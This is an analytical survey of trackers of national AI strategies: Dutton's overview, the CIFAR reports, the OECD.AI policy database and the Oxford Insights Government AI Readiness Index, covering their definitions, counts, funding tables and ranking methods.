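# Tracking and comparing national AI strategies: Dutton's overview, OECD.AI, the Government AI Readiness Index and the Stanford AI Index

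## Defining and classifying national AI strategies: Dutton's overview and the CIFAR reports

A national AI strategy is a published government plan that coordinates a country's policies on artificial intelligence. A typical strategy sets goals for research, commits the government to training specialists and helping companies adopt the technology, and covers data and ethics. It may be published as a white paper, a website, a task force's report or an item in the annual budget. Many have titles such as "action plan" or "policy framework".

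Canada announced the first national AI strategy in March 2017. Japan published one the same month, and China, the United Arab Emirates and Finland followed later that year. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) give two reasons for the spread of these strategies. Governments saw AI entering health care, labour markets, public services and national security at once, which seemed to require a coordinated state response. They also saw other governments acting, and had come to regard AI as a source of economic power and geopolitical influence. Faveri and Bhasin found national strategies in 95 countries by the end of 2025.

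As national AI strategies multiplied, people began to track them, and four kinds of tracker are now in use. A narrative overview summarises each strategy in prose. The policy researcher Tim Dutton wrote the best-known one, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, built two reports on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a database with a record for each policy. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, produces a composite index, which combines many measurements into one score per government. Stanford University publishes a statistical report, the AI Index, with chapters on laws and public spending.

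### Dutton's overview of June 2018

Dutton published "An Overview of National AI Strategies" on the blogging platform Medium on 28 June 2018, fifteen months after Canada's announcement. He sorted the contents of the strategies into seven policy areas: scientific research, talent development, skills and education, adoption by the public and private sectors, ethics and inclusion, standards and regulations, and data and digital infrastructure. He then briefly summarized each government's goals, funding and later announcements. He also covered governments that had only promised a strategy, or that had AI policies but no overall strategy.

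Three of Dutton's entries show how much national approaches differed. Canada's strategy was a five-year, C$125 million programme for research and talent that did not cover most other policy areas. China's aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025, and be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States had no coordinated strategy, so Dutton described the Obama administration's reports and the Trump administration's more market-oriented approach.

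Dutton asked readers to comment if he had missed a country or got something wrong, and he updated the article in July. This helped him quickly cover a field in which documents appeared every few weeks in many languages. But coverage depended partly on who read the article, and anyone who cited it in August was citing a different text from the one published in June. The article also applied no formal test of what counted as a strategy. Even so, it has lasted well as a starting point, and Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put it first in a short reading list on the subject.

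### The first CIFAR report

In late 2018, CIFAR published *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a fuller version of the overview with Dutton as lead author. It added a definition, which the overview had lacked. The report defined an AI strategy as "a set of coordinated government policies" with the clear objective of maximising the potential benefits of AI for the economy and society and minimising the potential costs. Dutton called "coordinated" the key word, and most of the exclusions follow from it. The United States did not qualify because its federal government funded AI research and removed regulatory barriers without an overarching plan. Brazil's digital strategy and the Czech Republic's innovation strategy did not qualify because they mentioned AI without focusing on it. Nigeria's new agency for robotics and AI did not qualify because it was a single initiative.

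A country could therefore be among the world's strongest in AI and still not be on the list. Dutton put the United States and Russia in a separate group for this reason, and noted that both funded a large amount of AI research through their armed forces.

Dutton, Barron and Boskovic (2018) did not always apply the rule strictly. The tables in the French edition, *L'ère de l'IA*, list Denmark for its Strategy for Digital Growth, which looks much like the kind of document that kept Brazil out. Australia qualified with a budget measure from a general science and technology plan.

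For the contents of the strategies, Dutton reworked the seven areas of the Medium article into eight:

- scientific research: new research centres and programmes, or more public money for existing ones
- AI talent development: chairs, fellowships and degrees for specialists
- skills and the future of work: science teaching, digital skills and retraining for everyone else
- industrialisation: help for companies to adopt AI, including money for start-ups
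- ethical AI standards: councils or task forces to write standards or regulations, and research on transparent AI
- data and digital infrastructure: open datasets and test environments
- AI in government: pilot projects in public services and administration
- inclusion and social well-being: growth that reaches everyone, and a more diverse AI community

The main changes were to split adoption by companies from adoption by the state and to separate inclusion from ethics. The ethics category also absorbed standards and regulation. The classification has no heading for safety in the narrower sense of testing systems and assessing their risks. For example, the United Arab Emirates' statement that it would consider a law on the safe use of AI appears under ethics.

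Dutton's team then judged how much funding and attention each strategy gave to each of the eight areas and showed the results in a heat map of countries against policy areas, with darker green for more emphasis. To treat all governments alike, they considered only what each strategy contained when first announced.

The shades in one row of this grid cannot be compared with those in another, because each row has its own scale. A dark square means that an area got a large share of that country's strategy, whatever the strategy's size. If South Korea had given an area a tenth of its pledge and received a pale square for it, that tenth would still be about US$195 million, roughly twice Canada's whole budget. Dutton warned readers about this. The basis for the shading also differs between countries, a problem he did not raise. Half of the strategies had no money attached, so their shading must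 rest on attention alone. For the other half, it combines attention with funding, and the report gives no formula for combining them.

Dutton counted 18 strategies as of November 2018, from 17 countries and the European Union. Industrialisation was the top priority in eight of them and research in seven, but research was among the top three priorities in 16 strategies, compared with 13 for industrialisation. Inclusion ranked last of the eight areas and the future of work second to last. Only five strategies touched on every area, and seven touched on four or fewer.

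Dutton sorted the 18 strategies into four types. Canada and South Korea had research and talent strategies. Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan aimed mainly at industrialisation. France, the United Kingdom and the European Union had comprehensive strategies, with money for nearly all eight areas. The remaining nine were guiding documents, which set objectives but had no funding when announced.

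The first three types describe a strategy's content, but the fourth describes whether it had been funded. China, Germany and India had goals in all eight areas, so they would have counted as comprehensive on content alone. The fourth label also reflects a strategy's status at only one point in time. China's plan was a guiding document in July 2017, but the government later announced a US$2 billion AI industrial park. By November 2018, five of the nine governments in this group had begun to carry out their plans. Mexico, whose paper Oxford Insights had helped write, was among those that had not.

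### What the early strategies pledged

Nine strategies included funding. The amounts below come from Dutton and colleagues, who converted them at July 2018 exchange rates.

| Government | Announced | Pledge | US dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | May 2018 | A$29.9 million | 21.6 million | four years |
| Singapore | May 2017 | S$150 million | 91.5 million | five years |
| Canada | March 2017 | C$125 million | 95 million | five years |
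| Denmark | January 2018 | DKK 75 million, then DKK 125 million a year | 11.7 million, then 19.5 million a year | until 2025 |
| Taiwan | January 2018 | NT$36 billion | 1.18 billion | four years |
| United Kingdom | April 2018 | £950 million | 1.24 billion | includes money from universities and industry |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion | 1.75 billion | five years |
| European Commission | April 2018 | €1.5 billion | 1.75 billion | listed as a level of annual investment to reach by the end of 2020 |
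| South Korea | May 2018 | 2.2 trillion won | 1.95 billion | five years |

The dollar figures range from under US$25 million to nearly US$2 billion, but they are not comparable enough to rank the countries. The British figure is the only one in the table recorded as including private investment, which accounts for over £300 million of it. Denmark's small yearly sums add up to about US$148 million by 2025, more than Canada's total, but they fund digital policy in general. Currency conversions also differ between sources. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* converts Singapore's S$150 million to US$113 million, while CIFAR gives US$91.5 million, a gap far too large to be explained by exchange rate changes between 2018 and 2020.

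Better arithmetic would not fix all of these problems. In their OECD note *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) found that annual budgets for AI research are often not stated explicitly, and that no comprehensive method existed to track and compare them across countries. The table also shows only what governments announced, not what they later put under contract.

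### The second CIFAR report

CIFAR published the second edition of *Building an AI World* in May 2020, with Johnny Kung as lead author. Kung (2020) counted 28 strategies published by the end of January 2020, from 27 countries and the European Union, and another 18 in development.

Only 12 of the original 18 strategies carried over unchanged to the new list of 28. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the European Union had since published new or final strategies, which Kung counted in place of the earlier documents. Australia and Italy went back to "in development" under the new edition's criteria. Twelve governments were new to the list, including the United States, which had launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. The initiative met the definition, although *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* observes that it lacked specifics on its timeline and other practical matters.

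Money was scarcer in this second wave. Of the 16 strategies published between the two editions, eight had no funding figure. Funding for the other eight ranged from €6 million for a few measures in Malta to the European Union's pledge of at least €1 billion a year for research and €4.9 billion for other purposes. Germany set aside €500 million in its 2019 budget and intended to reach €3 billion by 2025. Kung concluded that most of the new strategies had either no new money or new money for only a few policies.

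Such figures depend heavily on which document is counted, as Denmark shows. In 2018 CIFAR listed the digital growth strategy for Denmark, with the sums in the table above. In 2019 the Danish government published a strategy devoted to AI, which earmarked DKK 60 million (US$8.9 million) up to 2027. That is less than a tenth of the earlier pledge, but the two figures come from different plans, so the difference does not imply that the government cut its spending on AI.

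Kung kept the eight policy areas and replaced the shading with a scale of specificity from 0 to 5. A strategy that never mentions an area gets 0, and one that only recognises its importance gets 1. Broad goals, or a plan to work out measures later, score 2 or 3. Specific measures, perhaps with money allocated to them, score 4 or 5. Each score is supposed to mean the same thing in every country, so the scores can be compared between countries, unlike the 2018 shades. The scores measure how concretely a government has written its plan, so a small programme set out in detail can score above a large one described in general terms.

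Across all 28 strategies, measures were most specific on industrial policy, talent, and data and digital infrastructure, and least specific on inclusion and AI in government. Many strategies recognised equity and inclusion as important principles, but few included precise measures to support them.

Kung also used the scores to group the strategies by computer. Each strategy becomes a row of eight numbers, and the distance between strategies *a* and *b* is

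d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₈ − b₈)²]

so two strategies that score 5 and 1 on ethics and agree on everything else are 4 apart. The procedure, called hierarchical clustering, starts with every strategy by itself and keeps merging the nearest groups, taking the distance between two groups to be the distance between their least similar members. All eight areas weigh the same in this calculation, however much or little money lies behind them.

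The strategies fell into three clusters: those centred on research and development, comprehensive ones with less specific measures, and comprehensive ones with specific measures. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which all published early, were in the first. Later strategies tended to cover most or all of the eight areas. Kung suggests that the European Union contributed to this, because its own plan was comprehensive and it urged member states to have similar ones in place by mid-2019. The new grouping also drops the awkward fourth type of 2018, since money no longer defines a separate category.

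CIFAR has a stake in the subject of its reports. The Canadian government appointed it in 2017 to develop and lead the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which both reports present as the first in the world. The arrangement has since changed somewhat. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, and CIFAR describes itself in its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) as a "core partner" since 2017. The reports' classifications show little sign of favouritism, as both place Canada among the narrower strategies. CIFAR's stake matters more for what the reports leave out. Both editions disclaim any attempt to evaluate the strategies, and the second also declines to draw causal links between a country's strategy and the state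 of its AI sector. Kung ends with a list of questions for other researchers, the first of which is how far governments had followed through on their published strategies.

### How many strategies were there?

Three weeks after the cut-off date of Kung's count, the education market-research firm HolonIQ published a figure nearly twice as large. Its *50 National AI Strategies* (2020) maps 50 strategies that together represent 90 per cent of world output. The individual entries explain most of the difference between the two counts.

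Kung also credited 25 of the 50 countries with a published strategy and listed another 17 in a table of strategies still in development. Brazil, for example, had just closed a public consultation, Argentina was drafting its strategy, and Tunisia had a task force. The New Zealand entry is a report by an independent industry forum. The remaining eight countries are in neither of Kung's groups: Colombia, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand and Vietnam. Thailand is among the 50 for draft ethics guidelines and Pakistan for a training initiative. South Africa has no specific AI strategy, according to its entry, which instead cites a manufacturing programme that takes AI into account.

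HolonIQ's number is better understood as a count of countries with some AI policy activity, but it still omits three of Kung's 28 (Serbia, Taiwan and the European Union).

The total depends on more than the definition of a strategy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* found that more than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada by December 2020, with drafts and announcements listed separately. Faveri and Bhasin give 49 countries for the same date, even though they count only documents that are strictly about AI and cover the whole country, which excludes digital strategies and plans for a single sector. They most likely found more because they checked all 205 UN member and non-member states one by one, and did so years later, when documents that were obscure in 2020 had become easier to find.

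Trackers also differ on which document counts as a country's strategy, and therefore on the strategy's date. CIFAR dates Singapore's to May 2017, when the government launched its AI Singapore programme. The AI Index dates it to 2019, when the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy came out, and notes that this document mentions no funding. Colombia has a 2019 strategy in the AI Index, a first draft in HolonIQ's list and no entry in Kung's. A further study, cited in *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), analysed 34 national plans published between October 2016 and January 2020. That period begins five months before the publication of the strategy that the other trackers call the first.

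The counts are much closer for large economies. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *G20 AI Strategies* (2019), from George Washington University, counted 12 G20 members with a strategy by August 2019, and Kung's tables list 11 for the same month. The counts differ widely for smaller and poorer countries, where a task force or a consultation may be the only sign of a policy for years. The OECD avoided part of the problem by counting individual policies as well as strategies. Galindo and colleagues report that by 2021 its database held more than 620 of them from over 60 countries and the European Union.

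## Collecting and labelling policies: the OECD.AI database

In May 2019, OECD countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of the ten principles describe trustworthy AI systems, covering inclusive growth, fairness and human-centred values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five recommend that governments invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, create a favourable policy environment, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally. The OECD's governing council wanted a report within five years on how countries had put the Principles into practice, which required a record of what those countries were doing. The OECD launched the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website, in 2020, and built its policy database jointly with the European Commission.

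Each entry in the database is a policy initiative, which can be a strategy, law, programme, public body or other government measure. This breadth avoids disputes over what counts as a strategy but makes the total number of entries harder to interpret.

### How a policy enters the database

Most entries come from national contact points, officials who report on behalf of their governments. The OECD sends them a structured survey twice a year, according to its report to ministers on the Principles (OECD, 2024). The contact points list each initiative and its policy instruments, such as grants or regulations, and fill in fields for its description, budget and target groups. The OECD also records the responsible body and links initiatives to the Principles. Users of the original database could browse by country, policy instrument or target group.

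In 2025 the OECD replaced that database with the Policy Navigator. It added initiatives from international organisations, improved the filters, sped up publication and put a last-update date on each entry. The OECD has since introduced a new submission form for contact points. As of June 2026, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, submissions appear on the site immediately, so new entries can be online before anyone at the OECD has checked them. OECD analysts and contact points review the entries, and the contact points validate their data twice a year, but the OECD does not assess whether the policies work.

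The Navigator has an entry for itself, under its other name, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). The entry shows how uneven the information can be.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Added | 9 July 2025, by a national contact point |
| Updated | 25 December 2025, by an OECD analyst |
| Description | A platform for governments to share AI policies |
| Category | Intergovernmental or supranational frameworks and initiatives |
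| Initiative type | Other |
| Status | Active |
| Start year | 2019 |
| Binding | Non-binding |
| Initiative overview | "To be determined" |
| Other relevant web addresses | Empty |
| Budget, target group, responsible body, AI Principle | Not shown |

The overview was still a placeholder after an analyst updated the entry. The start year is also doubtful, because the OECD told its ministers that it began tracking AI policies in 2020.

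An outside audit gives some idea of how common such gaps are. Susan Aaronson, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, compared the whole database with national websites in August 2022. For CIGI's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), she examined 814 entries from 61 countries and the European Union. About 30 were blank and four were duplicates.

### What the number of initiatives measures

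The database had 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. In March 2025, the page for the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) put the total at over 1,000, from 69 countries and territories and the EU. The Navigator started with over 1,300, and by June 2026 it had 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions.

Some of the thousand initiatives added between the last two counts may be older policies that the OECD had not yet recorded. It had planned to import initiatives from a separate project on EU countries, and it searched for missing policies before releasing a new tool in 2026. The Navigator also includes many things that few people would call a policy. At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed Canada's new national strategy on the same page as a municipal ordinance from Escobar in Argentina and Minute, an app that summarises meetings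 for public servants. Of the 20 entries on that page, 11 were software tools or platforms, or one office's use of a language model. Each counts as one initiative, as a national law would. Users can filter by category to find strategies and laws, but the headline total does not weight initiatives by size or legal force.

A country may also have a high count because its contact point reports diligently. OECD staff told Aaronson that some contact points report everything their governments do while others report less, and that contact points may lack complete information from the many agencies working on AI. Russia had reported nothing by August 2022, although it had endorsed the Principles through the G20. In January 2024, the EU and the 46 countries that had formally adhered to the Principles accounted for 850 of the 1,020 initiatives, or about 18 each, while the other jurisdictions averaged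 about seven. Adherents may well have more AI policies, but they also have more reason to report them, because the OECD uses the entries to judge whether they are following the Principles. The OECD told its ministers that the "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrated the adherents' commitment. The count is weak evidence of commitment, because it rises with every entry a government submits, whatever the policy achieves.

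Labels cause similar problems. Aaronson found the OECD's initiative types unclear and made her own. In the tables of *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, part of the same study, only 41 initiatives have a word such as "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles, while the OECD counted 170 under its principles for trustworthy AI. Her test was narrow, because a regulation such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making can make AI more trustworthy without having any of those words in its title. But the OECD can also apply its labels generously. Its database included Simplex, a Portuguese programme to simplify administration, though Aaronson could find no connection between it and AI.

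Some entries are also out of date or contain dead links, as Aaronson found. The consultancy Oxera (2026), which uses Navigator data for a map of European AI policies, still had to make corrections for its June 2026 edition. It removed six policies that had expired in 2025, added four that the Navigator lacked, and replaced some titles and links with more recent or authoritative ones. Keeping expired policies is reasonable in a historical record, and the Navigator has a status field to mark them. The update dates also help, but a recent date shows only that someone edited the entry, as the Navigator's own entry demonstrates.

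### The AI Policy Toolkit and the OECD.AI Index

The OECD has built two further tools around the observatory. One, the AI Policy Toolkit, launched in June 2026, helps governments find and address gaps in their policies. Officials start with a questionnaire on governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, adoption, and skills. They mark each possible measure, such as an AI training programme for public servants, as "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The Toolkit then lists the gaps and suggests examples of what other countries have done about them, giving preference to the user's own region. Officials can also skip the questionnaire and go straight to the examples.

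The examples come from the Navigator and the OECD's own publications. Software first searches for passages related to a policy area, and three language models then classify whether each document addresses it. Documents that at least two models mark as relevant with enough confidence go straight to users. OECD analysts review borderline cases, and documents that no model marks as relevant are dropped. The OECD has not yet calibrated the models against a fixed set of human judgements, and did not formally test the whole Toolkit before its first release.

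The first version of the questionnaire leaves out any measure for which the OECD found no relevant example, so the Toolkit misses any gap that no policy in its collection addresses. The OECD publishes a list of these omissions and uses it to guide further collection. The questionnaire also gives the same answer, "No/Don't know", to officials who know a policy is missing and to those who are unsure whether one exists.

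The first findings come from 14 interviews the OECD held with government officials and development agencies while designing the Toolkit. Interviewees said that turning a strategy into concrete measures was harder than writing it. Emerging economies most wanted help identifying gaps, while advanced economies wanted details of implementation and enforcement.

The OECD.AI Index measures how far countries have implemented the Principles. In its technical paper, the OECD (2026) groups 28 indicators into five components, one for each recommendation to governments. The OECD fills in missing values, converts the indicators to a common scale, then weights and combines them, so the results depend partly on the chosen weights. The index covers only OECD members and profiles each country's relative strengths and weaknesses. The OECD says the index is not meant as a ranking or a measure of overall AI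 readiness. It also urges caution in comparing years, because the indicators and data may change.

### How governments coordinate AI policy

CIFAR required coordination before it counted something as a strategy, while the OECD describes how governments organise that coordination. Galindo and colleagues described four arrangements in 2021, and the 2024 report to ministers added committees that bring several ministries together. The examples below come from those two reports.

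| Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|
| An existing ministry or office leads | Estonia's economic affairs ministry, the French Prime Minister's Office |
| A new coordinating body | the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, Singapore's National AI Office |
| A council or committee across ministries | Egypt's National Council for AI, the governance committee of Brazil's AI strategy |
| An expert advisory group | Austria's Council on Robotics and AI, Canada's Advisory Council on AI |
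| An ethics or oversight body | Germany's Data Ethics Commission, New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group |

Governments often combine these arrangements. In the 2021 overview, the United States had a lead office in the White House, a new National AI Initiative Office and an advisory committee. Where an existing ministry led the work, it was usually responsible for communications technology, the economy or finance, or education and science. Neither report counts how many countries use each arrangement.

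By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were developing one. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, reports that 24 of the EU's 27 members had strategies by December 2024, but only 12 had dedicated budgets for them. The others paid for AI through individual ministries' projects or wider digital programmes. Most combined central leadership with coordination between ministries and consultation outside government. Some had trouble monitoring their strategies because responsibility for the projects was spread across ministries.

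The OECD checked these findings more thoroughly than an ordinary database entry. It researched each country, surveyed all 27 governments and interviewed officials from 23 of them, partly to resolve inconsistencies in their answers. It then asked the authorities to validate the notes on their countries. This can correct errors, but it still leaves governments with a large say in how the OECD describes them.

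### Few published evaluations

By July 2020, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had published reports on how their strategies were being implemented. Galindo and colleagues expected more countries to follow as their strategies matured. In 2024 the OECD still described monitoring and evaluation as rare, and again expected them to spread. For the 2025 report, more than half of EU members told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the results.

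Aaronson audited the 48 initiatives that governments had marked as evaluated in the database and found only four evaluations, plus three that she classed as in progress. Of the other 41 initiatives, 27 had no link to an evaluation and eight linked to ordinary reports, which described a programme without testing whether it had met its objectives. The remaining six had broken links, pages without the evaluation, or a document she could not translate. She considered the four evaluations useful and credible, but not fully independent.

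OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives had begun in 2019 or 2020, so it might have been too early to evaluate them. They also said they encouraged governments to evaluate their programmes and plan what data to collect. The timing explains part of the shortage, but Aaronson pointed out that some of the programmes were decades old. She also could not have found evaluations that governments kept private, so her count of four covers only public evidence.

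Many strategies are hard to evaluate because they lack performance indicators or milestones. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) notes that few governments set them, and names only Finland, France and Hungary within the EU. Argentina's 2019 plan was unusually detailed, with 43 objectives, 79 actions and more than 70 indicators. The paper also dates Canada's first progress report to 2023, at least three years later than the OECD does, so a list of countries that monitor their strategies depends on what counts as a progress report.

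### Are national strategies becoming more alike?

The OECD mostly compares policies as governments have reported them. In their August 2026 study, Faveri and Bhasin instead read the strategies. They consulted OECD.AI and similar collections, but built their own list because they found the existing ones outdated or based on a different definition. After excluding strategies that were not public or not in English, they had 74 national documents, counting updated versions separately, and regional strategies from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region.

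Faveri and Bhasin looked in each document for goals, approaches to achieving them, and principles to respect. They developed a list of codes from the texts, then reread every strategy and copied the passages that supported each code into a spreadsheet. For example, Spain's plans for training grants supported the code for increasing the number of highly skilled AI workers. They then recorded each code as present or absent and added up the results by year of publication.

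| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 35 included human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments agree more on the language of ethics than on specific commitments, and warn of "ethics washing". CIFAR's second report found a similar gap on inclusion. The low figure for national security may be misleading, because governments often cover military AI in separate defence strategies.

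The match between national and regional strategies varied by region. National strategies in Africa matched the African Union's closely, with only two national goals missing from the regional document. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with little AI policy expertise may have used the continental strategy as a template, though their method cannot show that copying caused the similarity. EU members largely agreed with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation, but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. Nordic and Baltic countries shared broad ethical values with their regional strategy but often had different practical goals.

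The totals for all 74 documents are more reliable than the study's claim that convergence accelerated after 2020. Eighteen of the strategies date from 2019 and only nine from 2020, so the yearly count of almost any code will rise and fall with the number of strategies published. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem but decided against percentages because some years had so few strategies. In 2017 there were only three, so a single document would shift the result by 33 percentage points. The yes-or-no coding also gives a passing mention of research the same value as a funded programme.

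## Scoring and ranking governments: the Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights scores each government out of 100 and ranks them all, whereas the OECD leaves readers of its database to judge which governments are ahead. The consultancy launched its Government AI Readiness Index in 2017 for OECD members only. The second edition, Oxford Insights' *2019 Government AI Readiness Index* (2019), covered 194 countries and territories, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The eighth and latest edition is for 2025.

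### How the index worked before 2025

Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The methodology annex of Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) groups 39 indicators into ten dimensions under three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The firm's researchers checked whether each country had a national AI strategy and an ethics framework. Almost everything else came from existing datasets, such as World Bank ratings of government effectiveness, the UN's survey of online services and a list of the world's top 500 supercomputers. The researchers used the OECD database, among other sources, to look for strategies, so gaps in that database could carry over into the index.

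The indicators have different units, so Oxford Insights first put them on a common scale:

score = 100 × (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum is zero for most indicators. For mobile subscriptions, for example, the firm set the maximum at 130 per 100 people, so a country with 91 scored 70. A few countries have so many AI "unicorns", start-ups worth at least US$1 billion, that scoring the raw counts would leave everyone else close to zero. For eight lopsided indicators, including this one, the firm replaced x with the logarithm of 1 + x. If the leading country had 99 unicorns and another had nine, the second would score 50 instead of 9.

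Oxford Insights then averaged the indicators in each dimension, the dimensions in each pillar, and the three pillars. Indicators were therefore weighted equally only within a dimension, although Oxford Insights described them all as equally weighted. The strategy indicator was the only one in its dimension, which was one of four in the government pillar, so it was worth 1/4 × 1/3 of the total, or 8.3 points out of 100. The ethics framework indicator was one of five in its dimension and was worth only 1.7 points. New Zealand had no strategy in 2023 and came 49th with 60.18. Publishing one could alone have raised its score to 68.51 and its rank to 25th.

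The index included every country with data for more than half of the indicators. Oxford Insights filled most of the gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. For 26 of the 193 countries, more than 40 per cent of the data were estimates, so their scores partly reflect data from similar countries in the region. Most of the 26 were very small or very poor, but they also included Taiwan, which ranked 19th. A few indicators also relied on old data, from 2019.

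### The 2025 redesign

In the corrected *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They argue that public services are only one source of benefits, and that governments also have to manage the harms of AI and help the rest of the economy adopt it. The 2024 figures below come from the Tashkent Times and *Data Critique*, a commentary on the dataset on a University of California, Los Angeles website.

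| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | readiness to use AI in public services | capacity to harness AI to benefit the public |
| Countries | 188 | 195 |
| Indicators | 40 | 69 |
| Dimensions | 10 | 14 |
| Pillars | three, with equal weights | six, with unequal weights |

The seven additional countries, among them North Korea, Monaco and Tuvalu, are those Oxford Insights left out in 2024 for lack of data. Iida and colleagues do not explain in the report how they handled missing data this time.

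The report also omits the weights of the six pillars, but it gives every country's pillar scores and the total scores of 16 countries, which are enough to infer the weights. The next table applies the inferred weights to the United Kingdom. They reproduce 14 of the 16 totals to within 0.01.

| Pillar | What it covers | Inferred weight | UK score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | a national AI policy, resources for it, international co-operation | 10% | 100 | 10.00 |
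| AI infrastructure | computing power, technical infrastructure, data | 25% | 72.49 | 18.12 |
| Governance | principles, public sector practice, regulatory compliance | 15% | 92.27 | 13.84 |
| Public sector adoption | digital policy, use of AI by government, online services | 15% | 68.93 | 10.34 |
| Development and diffusion | the AI industry, skills, use by companies and researchers | 25% | 68.46 | 17.12 |
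| Resilience | social and economic adjustment, safety and security risks | 10% | 83.30 | 8.33 |
| Total | | 100% | | 77.75 |

A simple average of the six scores would give the United Kingdom 80.91. The actual total is lower because half of it depends on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, where the country scores about 70. Countries with a lot of computing power and a large AI industry do better on these two pillars. This weighting is defensible, but a government that cared most about protecting the public might give more weight to governance and resilience.

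### Results, and how far they depend on the weights

The next table compares the top 12 with the order that equal weights would produce. Totals missing from the report are calculated from the inferred weights. Australia's total is also calculated this way, because the figure in the report's text contradicts the report's ranking.

| Rank | Country | Total | Simple average | Rank with equal weights |
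|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 88.36 | 87.68 | 1 |
| 2 | France | 80.81 | 82.96 | 2 |
| 3 | United Kingdom | 77.75 | 80.91 | 3 |
| 4 | Netherlands | 77.18 | 79.86 | 6 |
| 5 | South Korea | 76.89 | 80.46 | 4 |
| 6 | Germany | 76.78 | 78.58 | 8 |
| 7 | Singapore | 76.41 | 78.47 | 9 |
| 8 | China | 76.27 | 77.17 | 12 |
| 9 | Australia | 75.73 | 79.56 | 7 |
| 10 | Norway | 74.84 | 78.32 | 10 |
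| 11 | Denmark | 74.75 | 80.04 | 5 |
| 12 | Canada | 74.66 | 76.15 | 13 |

With equal weights, the first three places would stay the same. The large gap between the United States and everyone else is a real finding of the index, not a product of the weights. Below the top three, only 2.5 points separate the Netherlands in fourth place from Canada in 12th, so a modest change in the weights can change the order. Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth, because its high scores for policy capacity and resilience would count for more and its weaker infrastructure and AI industry for less. Its place outside the top ten is therefore mostly a result of the weights. China would drop from eighth to 12th even though its score would rise slightly, because most of its rivals would gain more.

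Adding up the pillars also lets a strong score in one offset a weak score in another. Under a geometric average, which multiplies the pillars together, the 18 countries with zero for policy capacity would have a total of zero. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a comparable index focused on human rights and the responsible use of AI, tested such choices and found that equal weights or a geometric average would noticeably change the ranks of a few countries, mainly in the middle of the table. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) recommends similar tests for the Global AI Index from the media company Tortoise. Iida and colleagues include no such tests in their report.

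Scores differ much more between regions than between the leading countries. North America averages 81.51, Western Europe 64.42, Eastern Europe 54.31 and East Asia 50.32, while Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest average, 29.12. But North America includes only the United States and Canada, and Canada scores only about ten points above the Western European average. The Pacific's average of 31.05 is also unrepresentative, because it combines Australia, in ninth place, with small island states, most of which rank below 130th.

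Iida and colleagues also found that governments were increasingly putting their strategies into practice, but that dedicated funding was still missing in many places, though they do not count how many. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that most OECD countries do fund AI in government. The two findings are compatible, since the OECD's members are mostly rich and it asked a narrower question. The OECD relied on a survey, so it has no 2025 scores for Germany or the United States, which did not take part. Oxford Insights can rank governments without their co-operation, but it depends on what it can find from outside.

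### The correction of January 2026

Oxford Insights first released the 2025 edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores, which governments and newspapers quickly picked up. It replaced the report in January. On 23 December, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had celebrated the country's 40th place (*+14 spots in a year*, 2025). A day later, Cruz reported that the Philippines had come 49th (*Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, 2025). The other December ranks below come from Cruz, the bank Credit Libanais, ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* and The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*.

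| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
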